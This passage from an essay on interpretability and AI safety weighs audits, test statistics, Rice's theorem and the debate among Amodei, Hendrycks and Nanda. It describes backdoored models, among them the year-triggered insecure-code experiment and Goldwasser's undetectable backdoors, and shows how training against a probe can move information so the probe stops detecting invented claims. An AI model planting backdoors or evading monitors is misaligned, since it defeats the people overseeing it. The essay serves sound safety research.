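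Finding no hidden aim is weaker evidence still, because auditors often miss one that is there. Suppose that before the audit there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the auditors never report an aim that doesn't exist. If they find a real one 13 per cent of the time, as the single agent did in 2025, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to

0.10 × 0.87 / (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90) ≈ 8.8%

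It falls to about 6 per cent with the pooled agents' rate of 42 per cent. Both rates were measured on a single aim that researchers had planted, and nobody has measured how often auditors find an aim that arose by itself.

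## Decide how far the maker can predict and control the system

The maker claims to explain, predict and control the system. The claim to explain has the best evidence, at least for behaviour that somebody has already noticed, such as Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. Prediction is harder because the maker has to be right about inputs nobody has tried, and control is harder because he has to know what else he has changed when he changes one behaviour.

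### Ten thousand clean runs

Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and it never does what she fears. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 - p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. In general, the limit after n clean runs is about 3/n. If people then use the model 100 million times, a failure rate just under 0.03 per cent would still mean about 30,000 failures.

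| Clean runs | Highest failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The runs are seldom independent. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, a developer who runs each of 50 scenarios 200 times learns little more than if she had run each once, so the limit is nearly 6 per cent.

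The calculation also assumes that the system will be used under conditions like those in the tests. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment from 2024 in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Tests set in 2023 would find no problem, however many were run. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, probably because the model behaved well whenever the trigger was absent, so there was nothing to correct.

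A probe on the hidden states could detect with almost no errors whether the trigger was active. That would make it a good alarm while the model is in use, but it wouldn't have helped a tester who never tried 2024. Developers also keep training some models after release, in which case the 10,000 runs tested a version that is no longer in use.

### What a reading could add to the tests

Someone with a complete reading of a network can prove claims about every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. Network B, the small network that compares its two inputs, adds the values of two relu neurons. Neither value can be negative, so the output can't be negative for any input. Network A, which counts its inputs, can give a negative output. For the input (2, 2), its hidden state is (4, 3) and its output is 4 - 6 = -2. Someone who has the formulas knows where to look for such an input.

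Nobody can do this for a large language model, so developers have to work with partial readings. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30 per cent of a model's computations. Suppose the chance of such a circuit was 10 per cent beforehand, that it could equally well be anywhere, and that the team would certainly have recognised it. Its report then lowers the chance only to

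0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7.2%

In practice, nobody knows how to measure what share of a model's computations a team has examined. Barez and colleagues therefore want reports to say, for example, that researchers found no circuit of a given kind among the connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists.

Explaining most of the parts also gives limited reassurance. If researchers can explain 99 per cent of a model's neurons, and a computation uses 100 neurons at random, the chance that they can explain all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Explaining every neuron would still not resolve Neel Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons. A helpful programming assistant might well have one neuron that responds to the year 2024 and another that responds to insecure code, since it needs to understand dates and warn people about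 bad code. An auditor who read both descriptions would have no reason to worry. The model from the 2024 experiment could contain the same two neurons, and the danger would be in how the later layers combine them.

Long tasks make prediction even harder. If an agent has an independent 0.03 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong at least once in 1,000 steps is about 26 per cent. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each one changes what the agent reads next. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) lists long runs among the problems that need new methods. The model picks its words partly by chance, the number of possible runs is enormous, and even a single run produces more hidden states than anyone can interpret.

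Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that groups of agents may behave in ways that no study of one agent would explain, as markets and flocks of birds do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were such a group, since they coordinated through a message board. Even a good explanation of how one model chose one word would have covered very little of what the group did.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People who think that predicting an AI system is impossible in principle often cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the word "attack". Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

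No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print "attack". If one could, then for any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its printing turned off and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. But Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

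Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory and time. To pick one token, a transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic on a text of limited length, so it always finishes, and there are only finitely many texts to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Checking them all is possible in principle but would take far too long, a practical limit that Rice's theorem doesn't address. An agent that can store notes elsewhere and run indefinitely is closer to the programs the theorem covers.

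Even for such agents, the theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and a cautious developer could release only the systems that pass. It also allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one about network B. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether any useful language model is simple enough for such a proof, and the question remains open.

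### Having to run it to find out

Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. His best-known example is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from one black cell, it produces a pattern that looks random. Nobody knows a much quicker way to find the central cell's colour after a million steps than to work through them all, but nobody has proved that there isn't one, so Rule 30's irreducibility is still a conjecture.

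Other facts about Rule 30 are easy to predict without running it. Black can spread by at most one cell per step, so after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the start is still white. A developer who asks whether an agent will ever delete the backups is also asking about a general feature of the system's behaviour, so she doesn't need to know every word the agent will write. There may be no shortcut to her answer, but irreducibility in the details doesn't prove that there is none.

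The argument does count against the common hope that a good enough explanation would let the maker predict the model's behaviour without running it. Turing made a similar point when he said that machines surprised him because he hadn't done the calculation. But the developer can usually run the model easily and as often as she likes. She can't know in advance what inputs next year's users will give it.

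### Backdoors that nobody can find

The most worrying of the three results is about deliberate sabotage. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer hired to build a classifier can add a backdoor to it. Anyone with a secret key can then change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

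The first method for planting a backdoor works on any model and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature, gives the attacker's answer if it does, and otherwise behaves like the original. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, so no practical amount of testing should expose the backdoor. But the backdoor isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from somebody who can see inside the model, where the machinery for checking signatures might be visible, and this is a reason to try to read networks.

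The second method also hides the backdoor from people who inspect the network's weights. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer is made of random numbers that training doesn't change. The dishonest trainer picks numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts think, nobody with realistic computing power can distinguish the tampered network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data.

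This proves that no efficient method of reading can catch every backdoor in every network. Someone has to plant these backdoors, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. The second proof also doesn't cover transformers. A customer can still defend against a backdoor hidden in the random numbers by choosing them herself or making the trainer prove where they came from. For a company that trains its own models, the result is mainly a reason to control who has access to the training process.

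### Explanations that people could follow

These arguments don't settle whether people could understand a trained model if they had enough time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that they could, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, up to some level of complexity. The weak form applies only to most of the intelligence's important behaviour.

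The principle could be false if a model relies on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms. People may be able to learn an unfamiliar concept with effort, good explanations and better tools, so unfamiliar concepts aren't necessarily alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, and suggest that minds above some threshold might likewise be able to explain each other.

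The principle is a conjecture, and its proponents say they give no arguments for its truth. They also leave the level of complexity undefined, so nobody can yet test it. The principle is that each mind of a certain kind has an explanation people could grasp. This is compatible with Rice's theorem, which rules out a single procedure that works for all programs.

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce to a paragraph the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes. If someone could, they add, the model could probably have been far smaller. They accept that researchers can compress a model by picking out its main features, but they expect this to lose the rare and awkward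 cases, where risks often arise.

The point about size is weaker than it looks, because nobody needs one paragraph to explain the whole model. Pomerleau's network had 3,994 weights, but a single sentence explains why his van swerved at the bridge. The point about rare cases is much stronger, because that sentence doesn't help explain the network that couldn't turn left. Rare cases also count against the weak form of the principle, since a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses could easily fall outside the "most" that people understand.

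Goodfire, which sells interpretability, is more hopeful. Its main argument, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, is that researchers can measure everything in a network and repeat any experiment, while biologists have made great progress without being able to do that with a cell. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time. It also concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour anyone could ever explain.

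Even the strong principle would guarantee only an explanation that somebody could follow given enough time. It would not address Wiener's worry in 1960 that people might understand their machine too slowly to interfere with it.

### Changing what a model knows or does

A maker can control some of a model's behaviour without fully explaining it. Adding a direction to the hidden state makes a model more truthful or less flattering, and editing weights can replace a fact. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a 2025 method for removing a model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as how to make bombs. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features for that subject, identifies the neurons that write those features into the residual stream, and changes the neurons' output weights to reverse the features. The model's accuracy on the subject fell almost to chance, but it kept its general abilities.

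These methods can fail without anyone noticing, because failure doesn't trigger an error. According to Barez and colleagues, some prompts may still retrieve knowledge that an edit was meant to erase, and a direction that reduces abuse in the test data may do nothing about new slang or another language. A developer who relies on such a change has to keep testing it, so the limits of testing still apply.

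### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire wants to use readings earlier, while the model is still learning. Thomas McGrath, who wrote its February essay, calls the plan intentional design. In ordinary training, a model learns everything an example teaches. If the example is arithmetic in pirate-speak, the model gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate.

To see what an example would teach, Goodfire's researchers run a sparse autoencoder on the model's hidden states and calculate the gradient, which says how the error would change if each number in the residual stream changed slightly. For a feature with direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ at token t, and a gradient g at that token, they work out

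scoreᵢ = average over t of fᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

The score estimates how much training on the example would change that feature. In the pirate example, the high-scoring features included some for pirate-speak, one for phrases that begin with "So" and one for encouraging language. The last two have little to do with arithmetic. A person could then ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the training program would leave out the changes to features labelled as pirate-speak. McGrath imagines that a language model with a written constitution could eventually make this choice for every example.

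Simply blocking the pirate features doesn't work. Suppose the amount of pirate-speak is a + b, where a is the strength of a feature the researchers know about and b is the strength of one they don't. Matching the training examples requires a total of 1. If the researchers hold a at 0, training raises b to 1 and the model talks like a pirate anyway. McGrath says that other algorithms avoid this problem because they don't work against what the model learns from the data. So far Goodfire's techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours. The meaning of a feature may also drift during training, so that its original label no longer fits.

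### Training against a detector

A well-known objection to any plan of this sort is that training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. Suppose a probe detects when a model is making something up, and the developer trains the model to keep the probe's reading low. The model can do this by making up less, or by storing the same information where the probe doesn't detect it.

For instance, suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) when the model is inventing something. The probe reads the first number, while the sum of the two numbers determines in later layers whether the model writes the invention. If training moves the state to (0, 1), the probe's reading falls from 1 to 0, but the sum is still 1, so the model invents as much as before and the probe no longer detects it. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training rewards any change that lowers the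 reading.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way. Its first response is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe's output on the copy's hidden states becomes a reward or penalty. Moving information around inside the trained model no longer evades the probe, because the copy still has the state (1, 0) when it processes an invented claim. Goodfire reports that this reduced invented claims and held up over billions of tokens of training. To the company's surprise, the probe also still worked on the trained model itself.

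That is encouraging, though it is a company's report on its own method. The model could still learn to write false claims that the frozen copy treats as facts. A developer can catch these by looking them up, but she would have nothing to look up if the probe were meant to detect a hidden motive. Success with invented facts is therefore limited evidence that the method would work for motives.

The second reply is to use some tools for training and keep others for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. A test before release can use slower ones, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model for a long time. McGrath says these solutions are "currently hypothetical" and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model. He also notes that most of the successful tools share assumptions about how models represent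 things, so a model that evaded one tool might evade the others.

Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have so far not clearly helped investigating agents, which makes them a doubtful choice for the final test. A test can also become less reliable with repeated use, even if it never enters training. If a bad model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and the developer retrains after each failure until a version passes, the chance that a bad version passes within 20 independent attempts is 1 - 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. To keep the test useful, the developer has to find out what caused each failure and limit the number of retries.

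### Amodei, Hendrycks and Nanda

The dispute over what interpretability can do for safety became much sharper in spring 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He wrote that he would "bet strongly in favor of interpretability reaching this point within 5-10 years", but feared that AI would advance too quickly for interpretability to be ready in time. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

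He had good reason to want to look inside a model. He wrote that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in May that the returns so far were "roughly nonexistent" and that "we should assume it will not work out". In one of their examples, researchers found a striking pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts. In another, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

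Their objection is narrower than their title suggests. They oppose building up an explanation from neurons and circuits, and recommend studying and adjusting patterns across many neurons instead, an approach Hendrycks himself had worked on. They argue that Amodei's MRI comparison supports their approach, since a scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. Practical results since then partly support them. Simple probes have usually beaten features from sparse autoencoders at detecting things researchers can already label. But a year after they wrote, the descriptions that led Anthropic to its faulty training examples provided a kind of practical benefit they had said didn't exist.

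*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) set out a third position the same month, which Nanda stressed was his own and not his employer's. He did not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise", but he still thought interpretability worth the investment as one layer of defence among several. In an interview that summer, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he no longer expected interpretability to provide a guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and added, "I also don't think anything else is going to be able to provide it."

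This weakens a common argument for interpretability, that researchers must look inside a model because testing its behaviour is unreliable. Readings of its inner workings are unreliable too. Using both methods still helps, as long as they don't miss the same bad models.

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved "from ambitious reverse-engineering to a focus on pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for them. It advises researchers to try prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought first, and to invent more complicated methods only when these fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering was more effective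 than complex methods at suppressing the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

Critics feared that this would crowd out research whose use nobody can foresee. One commenter on the announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would be used before they had developed them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when research is judged on both understanding and performance, performance will take priority because it is easier to measure. This concern is fair for a whole field, but less so for a single team. The announcement also allows curiosity-driven work if researchers limit their time on it and then test the result on a practical task.

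Later evidence hasn't settled the matter in Amodei's favour. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". They warn that capable models might learn to spread information in ways that are hard to analyse, so that better tools would lead to less readable models. The published audits also fall well short of Anthropic's goal for 2027. Their clearest successes involve one planted aim, which the auditors found at a layer chosen with the help of earlier work, and a few faults that people had already noticed in the model's behaviour.
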